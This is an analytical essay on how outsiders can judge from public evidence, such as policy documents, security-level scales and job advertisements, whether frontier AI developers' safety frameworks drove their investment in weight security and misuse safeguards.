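# Judging from Public Evidence Whether Safety Policies Drove Security and Safeguard Investment at Frontier AI Developers

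## The claim that safety policies drive security work

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train models matching or exceeding the most capable ones of their day. Several have published a safety framework, a policy that specifies which model capabilities require which protections. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

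The companies wrote their safety policies voluntarily and can rewrite them. Anthropic nevertheless maintains that it built stronger protections because its policy had publicly promised them. It calls the policy a "forcing function", a commitment that makes an organisation do work it might otherwise postpone or neglect. An obvious objection is that a company with something so valuable to steal would have invested in security anyway.

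### Weights, security and safeguards

A model's value lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed about thirty experts on protecting weights, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring, which is why theft worries governments as well as shareholders. RAND judged that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

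Security means protecting the developer's own systems. When Anthropic described its stricter protections in May 2025, the security half ran to more than 100 controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, staff machines would run only approved software, and new limits slowed the flow of data out of the computing environment that holds the weights. (Weights are bulky, so a narrow exit makes theft slow and easier to spot.)

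Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model the company has deployed. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers, programs that check prompts and answers in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It backed these up by monitoring for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help the safeguards should block, and by running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

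The distinction between security and safeguards matters for the question of cause because a company has a stronger selfish reason to invest in security. RAND observed that the commercial motive to guard model weights had always existed. A company has less to gain from bioweapons classifiers, which use computing power, sometimes block legitimate customers, and mostly benefit people who never bought the product, though they may help protect its reputation. If a safety policy forced any investment, it was therefore more likely in safeguards.

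### From a capability to a protection

A safety framework consists largely of rules that require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a penalty by committing the company to pause training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them before it could meet the matching safety procedures.

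Anthropic sorted those procedures into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous weapons requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic theft. The stricter ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, and it is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

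Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, needed the protections, which complicates the if-then picture. It presented the step as a precaution that the policy allowed, taken partly to practise before the need became certain. The work that Anthropic credits to its policy therefore resulted from both the policy and a judgement about how cautiously to read it. Anthropic also noted, when it published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, that many of the measures were already in place.

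The other frameworks have the same basic structure. OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for several kinds of risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections.

Security teams can mean very different things by "protected," so RAND proposed a common scale. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

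| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Storing weights only on servers, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, attack drills by an elite outside team |
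| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights, eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes every measure from the levels below it, and RAND warned that cost and effort rise significantly at higher levels. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, and some thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and expected reaching it to require help from the national security community.

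Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and RAND's SL3 are defined differently. Both are meant to protect against capable attackers outside government. RAND's level also covers insiders, but Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. Treating the two as equivalent therefore overstates what Anthropic promised.

### What the companies have claimed

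Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) makes this claim in some detail. It reports that preparing for ASL-3 took a surge of effort, and that about 8% of all employees were working on security or closely related areas. According to the document, the policy's threat models and targets helped the security team "prioritize and motivate the necessary changes". The policy also gave structure to arguments about headcount and timelines, and brought up projects that people might otherwise have identified later or never discussed.

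That last remark is the closest Anthropic came in 2024 to describing what would have happened without the policy, and it is about noticing necessary work rather than funding it. In the same passage, Anthropic expected the 8% share to grow because models were becoming more valuable to attackers, a competing explanation that would apply equally to a company with no safety framework.

By February 2026 the wording was firmer. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3 of the policy, listed "an internal forcing function" first among the things it had hoped the RSP would be, and then wrote: "Our RSP did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards." It gave the classifiers as its example. It said less about security, noting only that the ASL-3 standard as a whole had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the company.

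The same announcement also listed disappointments. Capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected and had done little to build agreement about risk, and government had moved slowly. These admissions make the company somewhat more credible, but not much, because they mostly concern the science of testing models and politics, where failures are less awkward to admit than that the policy had failed to change its security programme.

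Anthropic stated the claim most broadly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced alongside version 3 of its RSP. The Roadmap is a public list of safety and security goals, most with target dates. Many of the goals require people in different departments and reporting lines to work together, and Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will force them to do so. It believes the RSP "served this function effectively in the past" and cites the ASL-3 protections, which include both security and safeguards, as an example.

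According to a later entry in the Roadmap's update log, Anthropic was starting a major project on data retention in May 2026 but decided not to set a new goal for it, because it felt that other internal processes would push the work forward well enough. By Anthropic's own account, then, a public goal is one of several ways it gets safety work done.

OpenAI has come close to making the same claim. In August 2026 its staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security controls and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. The company added that the framework "has already guided us through other capability transitions." Its example was June 2025, when its models were nearing the High threshold for biology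 and it outlined stronger safeguards. Saying that the framework guided OpenAI is weaker than saying it forced OpenAI to act, because a policy can guide a company through changes it would have made anyway.

OpenAI's record that summer also shows how hard it can be to separate a policy's effect from other causes. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for the new urgency: the Astra finding, and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some measures followed directly from the incident, such as an immediate halt to certain research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. At least one followed from the threshold. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring from the training and evaluation runs already covered by its new monitoring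 rules to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI cited both the finding and the incident for much of the rest, including a two-week pause in one kind of training. It also said the new approach went beyond the existing framework.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on an earlier revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. If that was still true in August 2026, the threshold determined when to act but staff had to work out what to do, which is another reason for caution about how much the framework dictated. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards.

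Google DeepMind's description of its practice suggests that its framework did not force it to add protections. In an update to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies protections before a model reaches the relevant threshold and "as part of our standard model development approach". If protections are standard practice, the framework describes what the company routinely does. The framework may have contributed to that practice, but the company did not say so in the update.

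The available statement from Meta is a pledge, reported in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, to secure the weights of its unreleased frontier models and restrict access to staff whose jobs require it. The pledge does not show what prompted the work. Meta has also released the weights of some models, including Llama 2, and has nothing to gain by guarding its own copies of those weights.

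### How a public goal is supposed to produce staff and priority

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, gives the fullest explanation of the mechanism. According to his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the process starts when a company publicly declares a goal that its leaders support.

Next, people inside the company learn of the goal and know that their colleagues know it too. This matters because a safeguard depends on many people. To make a model resist jailbreaks, engineers must fit classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs low. Other staff must deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked and decide who deserves an exemption. Partners who offer the model on their own platforms must run the same checks. Most of these people are busy with other work, some doubt the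 danger, and any of them could neglect the project. Once the goal is declared, people object to decisions that endanger it and may take them to management.

The penalty for falling short of a standard that the company itself associates with safety would be embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. To avoid this, managers assign people and engineering time to the work and give it higher priority.

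Karnofsky thinks most of the motivation came from this shared knowledge, and much less from the old threat to stop training. Whether he is right matters to critics of version 3, because Anthropic gave up that threat. Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous. If the prospect of a pause motivated staff, the Roadmap's softer goals should motivate them less.

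Missing a goal also embarrasses a company only if outsiders can tell that it missed, which is harder when the company judges its own compliance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The pressure a safety policy creates can also distort how a company assesses its models. Under the old RSP, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company acknowledged this gave it an incentive not to make the declaration. Staff facing an impossible target may work on the measurement instead of the protection. Karnofsky's remedy is to set ambitious but achievable goals, which is how Anthropic describes the Roadmap.

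### Why the answer matters, and why outsiders must infer it

Lawmakers have begun to build on these documents. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act, which all start to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. If publishing a framework causes a company to do more, such rules improve security somewhat without a regulator having to specify any controls. But if frameworks mostly describe what companies would have done anyway, the rules only provide information, and a government that wants stronger protection will have to require it directly. Even a strong effect would have limits. Karnofsky never believed that voluntary policies could make the risk very low on their own, and embarrassment won't get a company to SL5 if it needs a government's help to reach it.

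The new laws also make it harder to tell from now on whether voluntary safety policies drive security work. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law. But a newly hired security engineer may work on both frameworks, so the effect of voluntary policies is easier to see in evidence from before the laws.

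Outsiders cannot see a company's budgets or the meetings where it decides whom to hire. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. RAND accepted that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share, since a full account of the defences would help an attacker. Anthropic redacts its public Roadmap partly for this reason and shows the complete version only to full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the policy alongside the board.

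Even with full access, nobody could observe what Anthropic would have done if it had never adopted an RSP. The company's own staff have to imagine it, and the company has an interest in the answer because it has argued for laws modelled on its approach. Outsiders have only public evidence: job advertisements, staff figures, certificates, bug bounties, disclosed breaches, release dates and the recollections of people who were there. A safety framework could have produced any of this evidence, but so could a large customer's security questionnaire or attacks by hackers.

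## Turning the claim into predictions that evidence can test

A company that credits its safety policy with better security is making four claims at once:

1. Investment in security and safeguards rose.
2. It rose after the company adopted the policy, or as a model came near one of the policy's thresholds.
3. The investment went to the things the policy named.
4. Without the policy, the investment would have been smaller or come later.

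The last claim is about cause, and the other three can be true even if it is false. Suppose a developer already planned to restrict access to its weights, wrote that plan into a new policy and then carried it out. Investment would rise after the policy was adopted, and on the measures it named, even though the policy didn't cause the increase.

Most public evidence only helps to show that investment rose. More security job advertisements, a new certificate or a larger bug bounty all suggest that a company is doing more than before. Some evidence does not show even a rise on its own, such as Anthropic's figure of about 8% of employees working on security in May 2024, which came without an earlier figure for comparison. Dates help to establish timing. To check whether the money went to the protections the policy called for, an outsider needs a fairly detailed description of those protections,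 which security teams have good reason to withhold.

Evidence about what would have happened without the policy is the scarcest. Some comes from insiders such as Karnofsky, who writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses without something very much like the RSP. Other evidence comes from comparing companies, for instance in a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change over the same period in an unexposed group.

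### Spending, building and protecting

"Investment" is also ambiguous. It can mean the money and staff time a company spends, the protections it builds, or how hard it has become to steal the weights or misuse the model. Each can change without the others.

Spending can rise for a year without producing much, because new engineers need months to learn the systems or because salaries went up. Some controls are cheap to build. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights, for example, takes some software and researchers who are willing to wait. A finished control adds little protection if attackers have an easier way in. Protection can also fall while the budget and the controls stay the same, because attackers get better. Deleting old copies of the weights can improve protection at almost no cost.

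Karnofsky thinks the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, concentrate on protecting weights, and put more effort into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave a system. These are effects on investment, and he is much less enthusiastic about the protection achieved. Some staff believed ASL-3 security had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard that did not cover such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets it even without the egress controls.

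If he is right, the policy led the company to do work that the lower standard did not require. He also worries that the focus on weights led the company to neglect duller improvements that would have improved its overall security. A policy can therefore increase investment in one part of security at the expense of another, and an outsider who sees only the favoured part will overestimate the total effect.

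His claim about jailbreaks is stronger, because it concerns protection achieved. Even there, he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort.

### Rival explanations

At least five other causes could have produced the same public evidence. The policy's effect is testable only because each cause would leave a somewhat different pattern. The predictions below rest on reasoning about how companies behave, since developers do not publish what drove their security budgets.

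| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Company growth | Security staff increase in step with all other staff, especially after fundraising | A lasting rise in security's share of staff |
| Enterprise customers' demands | Certificates and controls over customer data, around the launch of business products | Classifiers that block some paying customers' harmless requests |
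| An earlier breach | A burst of work soon afterwards, mostly on the route the attacker used | Work already under way before the breach |
| Rising theft threats | A gradual increase at every developer with valuable secret weights, with or without a safety framework | Safeguards against misuse by customers |
| Legal or government requirements | Similar steps at all the companies covered, bunched before deadlines | Steps taken before anyone expected the requirement, or well beyond it |

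The theft explanation is the hardest to separate from the policy explanation. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, warns that a third factor can make two things rise together, as winter weather does with sales of mittens and snow blowers. Here the third factor is model capability, because a more capable model is both worth more to a thief and more likely to cross a threshold in the policy. Both explanations therefore predict that security hiring will climb as a threshold approaches, so the timing of that hiring is weaker evidence of the policy's influence than it appears.

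Misuse safeguards are more useful for telling the two apart, because fear of theft gives a company no reason to build classifiers.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a breach from that of a threshold when the two coincide, as the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. A few measures had a clear source, but either event could have caused the overall increase in security that summer.

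Rival explanations can also be true together. A growing company may have had the money for ten more security engineers anyway, while its policy determined what they built. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, points out that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, yet the standard methods gave explicit guidance only for those. "The claim is false" should therefore mean that the company would have invested about as much, about as early, without its policy. Showing that a rival is true is not enough, because customer demand and the threat of theft can matter a great deal while the policy still adds something. An assessor would do well to decide in advance how long a delay without the policy would count, for example six months, since almost any policy must have moved something by a week.

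### The dates of outside requirements

Governments began asking for the same protections before Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. That July, seven companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to secure unreleased weights against cyberattacks, run programmes to detect insider threats, limit access to weights to relevant staff, and offer bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic had therefore made at least two public promises that could explain any work it did on weight security after September 2023.

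The 2023 pledge may have been a weak cause of security investment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen signatories using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score for weight security was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. But a zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. As they acknowledge, the companies had not promised to publish their security practices and may have kept them confidential. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did about each commitment and say whether they would have done it anyway. Such reports would also answer much of the question of whether safety policies drove investment.

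Legal requirements came later. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, and the AI Act's obligations for such models began to apply on 2 August. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to have a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights.

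The White House unveiled another accord on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The deadlines followed on 3 December. Each company has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety (Reuters, December 2026, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

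Suppose Anthropic hires an outside safety auditor in December 2026. Version 3 of its RSP moves towards external review, so the hire fits the company's own policy. It also fits the accord, and Meta and Nvidia should be hiring auditors by the same date. The same hire a year earlier would have been much better evidence that the policy drove it, because there would have been fewer other reasons to expect it.

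Some later evidence is still useful. The accord's controls concern how models behave, including whether they access computer systems in unexpected ways. The accord can easily explain a new monitoring team, but not tighter security for model weights, which SB 53 might explain. Outsiders can also learn something when a company acts long before a deadline or goes well beyond the requirement.

The effect of Anthropic's policy is easiest to isolate from September 2023 to July 2025, a period that includes the company's first use of ASL-3 in May 2025. Even then, investment could have had other causes. The 2023 commitments applied throughout, and once the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, companies could prepare for obligations they knew were coming.

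### Process tracing

Political scientists face the same problem when they ask why a particular war began. They have one case, incomplete records and no way to rerun history. Many of them use process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. The investigator works out which details each explanation predicts, then looks for them in the case.

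Van Evera judges a prediction by its certainty and its uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the explanation could hardly be true unless the prediction held, and unique if it follows from no other known explanation. Both are matters of degree, and combining high or low certainty with high or low uniqueness gives four kinds of test.

A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique, meaning that it must hold if the claim is true but could also hold if the claim is false. His example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but many innocent people were there too. For a safety policy, one hoop test is whether the company did any new work on the protections the policy named. If it did none, the claim that the policy drove investment is very doubtful. New work would fit the claim, but it would also fit rival explanations.

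A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that is unique to the claim but not certain to appear even if the claim is true. For example, a dated memo might show that a manager rejected a security hire, then approved it because the RSP required the work. That would be very hard to explain if the policy made no difference. Failing to find such a memo would barely weaken the claim, since companies do not publish them.

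A doubly decisive test is both certain and unique, like a bank camera that films the robbers' faces. No public evidence about any AI developer comes close to this. A straw-in-the-wind test is neither certain nor unique. An executive's praise for the policy at a conference is an example. Such evidence can still add some support as part of a larger body of evidence.

In Collier's classification, passing a hoop test is necessary for accepting an explanation, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. He cautions against applying the categories rigidly, because the same piece of evidence can change category with the investigator's assumptions. For example, in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a surgical knife found on the dead horse trainer is a smoking gun if such knives are extraordinarily rare, and otherwise a straw in the wind.

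Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, goes further and withdraws his earlier use of "necessary" and "sufficient" as too categorical. Some evidence is always unavailable, some measurements are wrong, and an explanation nobody has thought of may fit the evidence better.

Missing records are especially hard to interpret when studying AI developers. Van Evera describes historians arguing over whether American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 to seize the Philippines. The leaders' diaries and letters mention no conspiracy. Some historians treat this as fatal to the theory, while its defenders reply that good conspirators leave no records. The two sides disagree about how confidently the theory predicts a record. Security teams also keep their work secret, so the lack of a public description is weak evidence that a control does not exist. The lack of an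 announcement is stronger evidence that a customer-facing safeguard does not exist, because customers notice when a classifier blocks them.

A deeper objection to the whole method is that details from a single case cannot directly show what would have happened without the policy. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, discusses a proposal to look instead at very similar cases where the supposed cause was absent, but objects that such cases are hard to find, which is certainly true with only a handful of frontier developers. Wang's partial solution is that different causes may produce the same general outcome but with different details, such as its timing, pace or location.

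A policy that names an unusual control would lead a company to build that control, for the models the policy covers, by the time the policy requires it, whereas a general fear of theft would lead the company to improve security wherever its engineers saw weaknesses. If the control a company builds, the models it protects and the timing all closely match the policy, that is some of the best evidence outsiders can get about what the policy changed.

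A match between a policy's wording and a control is useful evidence only if two assumptions hold. The wording must have come before the plan to build the control, but Anthropic noted in October 2024 that many of its planned ASL-3 security measures were already in place. The control must also be one that a competent security team would not have chosen anyway, which clearly rules out multifactor login.

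### Likelihood ratios and a worked example

Bennett shows how to replace the four categories with numbers. The likelihood ratio is how probable a trace is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves confidence unchanged. In his example, someone begins 40% confident in an explanation and finds evidence that had a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The ratio is 4, so confidence rises to 73%. If the search had found nothing, confidence would have fallen only to 36%.

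The probabilities in the next example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any AI company. An assessor starts with a 50% probability that the policy made security investment larger or earlier than it would otherwise have been, and considers each trace separately.

| Trace | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
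|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More security job advertisements | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| A control matching the policy's specific wording | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% | 32% |

More job advertisements for security staff are very likely if the policy mattered, but nearly as likely if it did not, because a growing company with valuable models hires security staff anyway. Finding them raises the assessor's confidence that the policy mattered by three percentage points, while not finding them would lower it by seventeen, so the advertisements are a weak hoop test. The matching control is less likely to be found, but it is also unlikely under most rival explanations. If the two traces are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 4.5 and the assessor's confidence rises to 82%, only slightly higher than the control alone would justify.

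Weak evidence can accumulate. Twelve independent traces, each as weak as the advertisements, would together be about as strong as the one matching control. But twelve advertisements from the same recruitment drive are far from independent, so together they provide weaker evidence than that.

Some evidence that fits the claim should reduce belief in it. Suppose security hiring jumps in the month after a serious breach. The probability of such a jump might be 0.3 if the policy drove investment, and 0.6 if the policy had no effect and the company was mostly reacting to events. The likelihood ratio is then one half, which lowers a starting belief of 50% to 33%.

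Bennett noted in 2014 that no full study of this type had yet carried out the calculation with explicit starting beliefs. He acknowledges the criticism that numbers drawn from judgement convey false precision, but answers that anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence is already making these estimates, and that writing them down lets other people dispute them. For example, someone who thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a competent security team would have built the matching control anyway gets a ratio of 2 and a belief of 67%. A sceptic who accepts the original ratio of 4 but starts at 20% ends at 50%. The first disagreement is about security engineering and the second is about how much to trust companies, so settling them would take different evidence.

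An assessor can also work backwards from a level of confidence to the evidence it requires. Moving from even odds to 95% confidence takes a combined likelihood ratio of 19. Anyone who claims that confidence from that starting point should be able to point to evidence that, taken together, is 19 times as probable if the policy mattered as if it did not.

The easiest way to reach 19 by mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a company publishes a post describing a new control that matches its policy. A newspaper reports the post, and a ratings group cites it when giving the company credit for the control. An assessor who treats the post and the newspaper story as separate traces, each with a ratio of 4, multiplies them to get 16 and arrives at 94%. Counting the rating as a third trace with the same ratio gives 64 and more than 98%.

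The correct answer is still 80%. Once the post exists, the newspaper is equally likely to repeat it whether or not the policy caused the work, so the story has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does the rating. Bennett's general rule is that evidence wholly determined by other evidence cannot change belief any further. If a reporter had examined the control or interviewed engineers who worked on it, the story would add some evidence of its own, though its likelihood ratio would be less than 4 if the company had chosen the engineers.

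## Job advertisements and staff numbers

Job advertisements are the most plentiful public evidence of security investment, because a company can keep its security budget secret but usually has to advertise the jobs it wants to fill. Outsiders can often date these advertisements to the day. The fact that a growing developer wants security engineers is very weak evidence that a safety policy drove the investment, since every rival explanation predicts it too. A carefully compiled series of advertisements is more useful because it can show whether security hiring outpaced other hiring, and the duties listed in each advertisement sometimes reveal why the company wanted the new person.

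### Building a series

A careers page shows only the jobs open today, so an assessor needs past copies, either from a web archive or from sites that repost advertisements. The company's own records are the best source of dates. Anthropic's job board runs on Greenhouse, a recruitment service that publishes a machine-readable record of each open job, including the date it first appeared. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) was posted on 22 January 2025 and was still open in August 2026. Fast AI Jobs' *Anthropic · Security Engineer*, on a reposting site, dates the same job 26 May 2026, so an assessor who relied on it would record the job as new sixteen months late.

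Greenhouse also gives the date of the last update. The record for that job was updated within 47 seconds of the records for Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) and *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026). Somebody probably changed standard text across the whole board on 21 August 2026, so the date is not evidence about any one job.

A live job board gives an incomplete record of past hiring, even when its starting dates are accurate. Jobs that the company has since filled or cancelled are missing, so hiring seems to speed up towards the present. The assessor has to use copies of the board saved at the time, at fairly frequent intervals. Jobera's *Anthropic* (2026), a page on another reposting site, gave an average listing time of 18 days in May 2026. Copies taken three months apart would miss most advertisements posted for only 18 days.

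Counting new advertisements separately from open ones also helps, because some jobs stay open for a year or more. A job that appears in twelve monthly copies of the listings may be a single vacancy that no suitable person has applied for, or a standing advertisement through which the company hires someone every month.

The assessor should define security and safeguard jobs in writing before counting them, since a definition can easily be stretched to raise the numbers. Job titles and departments are both poor guides. Fast AI Jobs found only five open "Security Engineer" roles at Anthropic in mid-2026, but that category leaves out managers, compliance staff and people who do security work under other titles. Anthropic's careers page lists *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* under technical programme management, although the person hired would oversee getting safeguards in place for model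 launches.

Some jobs exist because of the policy but do not protect anything themselves. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for a risk manager on its Responsible Scaling Team to test the company's plans for carrying out the RSP. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* role involves building tests of whether a model is safe to release. Such jobs should be counted separately, because counting them as security investment would make Anthropic's claim true almost by definition.

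Some job sites list the same job more than once. Ladders' *186 Job Openings at Anthropic* lists a "Security Controls Assurance Lead" once for San Francisco and again for New York, whereas Greenhouse keeps one record per job and puts all the cities in it. Totals also vary between sites. Jobera counted 393 openings at Anthropic, more than twice as many as Ladders, though on a different day. Twenty security jobs would be 11% of the Ladders total and 5% of Jobera's, so the number of security jobs and the total should come from the same copy of the same page.

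### Reading the duties

The duties listed in a job advertisement can be evidence of why a company invested in security or safeguards, as well as how much. For each job, the assessor notes whether the company mentions its safety framework, mentions a customer's or regulator's requirement, or gives no reason, and whether the work matches a protection that the framework describes.

Anthropic's advertisement for a *Head of Security Risk*, with a salary of $345,000 to $410,000, seeks someone to run the company's process for finding, measuring and dealing with security risks. The duties include keeping risk assessments in line with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two standards that business customers often expect suppliers to meet; HIPAA, the US health-privacy law; FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services; and the EU AI Act. The advertisement does not mention the RSP.

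The new head will also deal with AI risks established methods do not yet cover, and some of those may well be threats the RSP describes. But the only outside pressures Anthropic names are customers' standards and the law, so although the job is real security investment, it fits two of the rival explanations better than it fits the policy. Counting advertisements can also badly understate hiring. The new head will build a team of four to six engineers, so this one advertisement may represent as many as seven jobs.

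Anthropic's March 2026 advertisement for a *Security Labs Engineer* suggests that the RSP prompted the role. Anthropic wrote that the RSP "commits us to launching structured security R&D projects", each lasting roughly six months. In one, the engineer would build an extremely isolated mock research environment and measure how much the isolation slowed researchers down. Another would test whether researchers could do all their work without touching the raw weights. The engineer's reports would inform the company's long-term security design and its "RSP commitments".

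Few customers would ask for such projects, and no law requires them. The timing also fits, since Anthropic had published version 3 of the RSP only weeks earlier. A match between an unusual control and a policy's wording is good evidence of cause, and this advertisement comes closer to such a match than any of the others. The main doubt is whether the policy came first, since Anthropic writes its own policy and may have included the projects because its security team already wanted to do them.

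By the summer, Anthropic had rewritten the advertisement under the same posting number. The new version opens with the theft explanation, that AI capabilities are rising steeply and well-resourced adversaries want these systems. A copy of Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* (2026) on Fast AI Jobs has this opening and a posting date of 17 July. Someone who collected the advertisement in March would have classed it as driven by the policy, but someone who collected it in July might have classed it as driven by the threat and dated it four months too late.

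Both openings can be true, but neither records how Anthropic approved the job. Advertisements are written to attract applicants, and mentioning the RSP may appeal to an engineer who worries about AI safety. Suppose the chance of finding at least one security advertisement that credits the policy is 0.6 if the policy drove investment and 0.4 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a starting belief of 50% to 60%. The nature of the projects deserves more weight than the reason the advertisement gives for them.

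Advertisements for safeguard jobs are more informative than those for security jobs, since fear of theft cannot explain them. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruiting post on a discussion forum, a member of the Safeguards team tied the hiring to the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic had activated for Claude Opus 4 in accordance with its RSP. The team member wrote that the team now had to do "a great job of protecting the world" if Claude could help with dangerous capabilities. The team was hiring several people, including managers, to work on systems such as the classifiers that run on every conversation with Opus.

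This is still a recruiter's account, but it describes a plausible chain in which Anthropic activated a standard that required classifiers to work well, and the team then needed more people to run and improve them. Evidence of safeguard hiring may therefore appear after a threshold decision as well as before it, since a classifier needs maintenance for as long as the model is on sale. Anthropic first advertised for its safeguards research engineer in October 2025, five months after activating ASL-3, and was still advertising ten months later.

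### Numbers, shares and the growth of sales

The number of security advertisements mostly tracks how fast a company is growing. Security's share of all advertisements corrects for growth, but it also changes whenever another department expands or shrinks.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined openings at developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Over the year to March 2026, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson did not publish a share for security.

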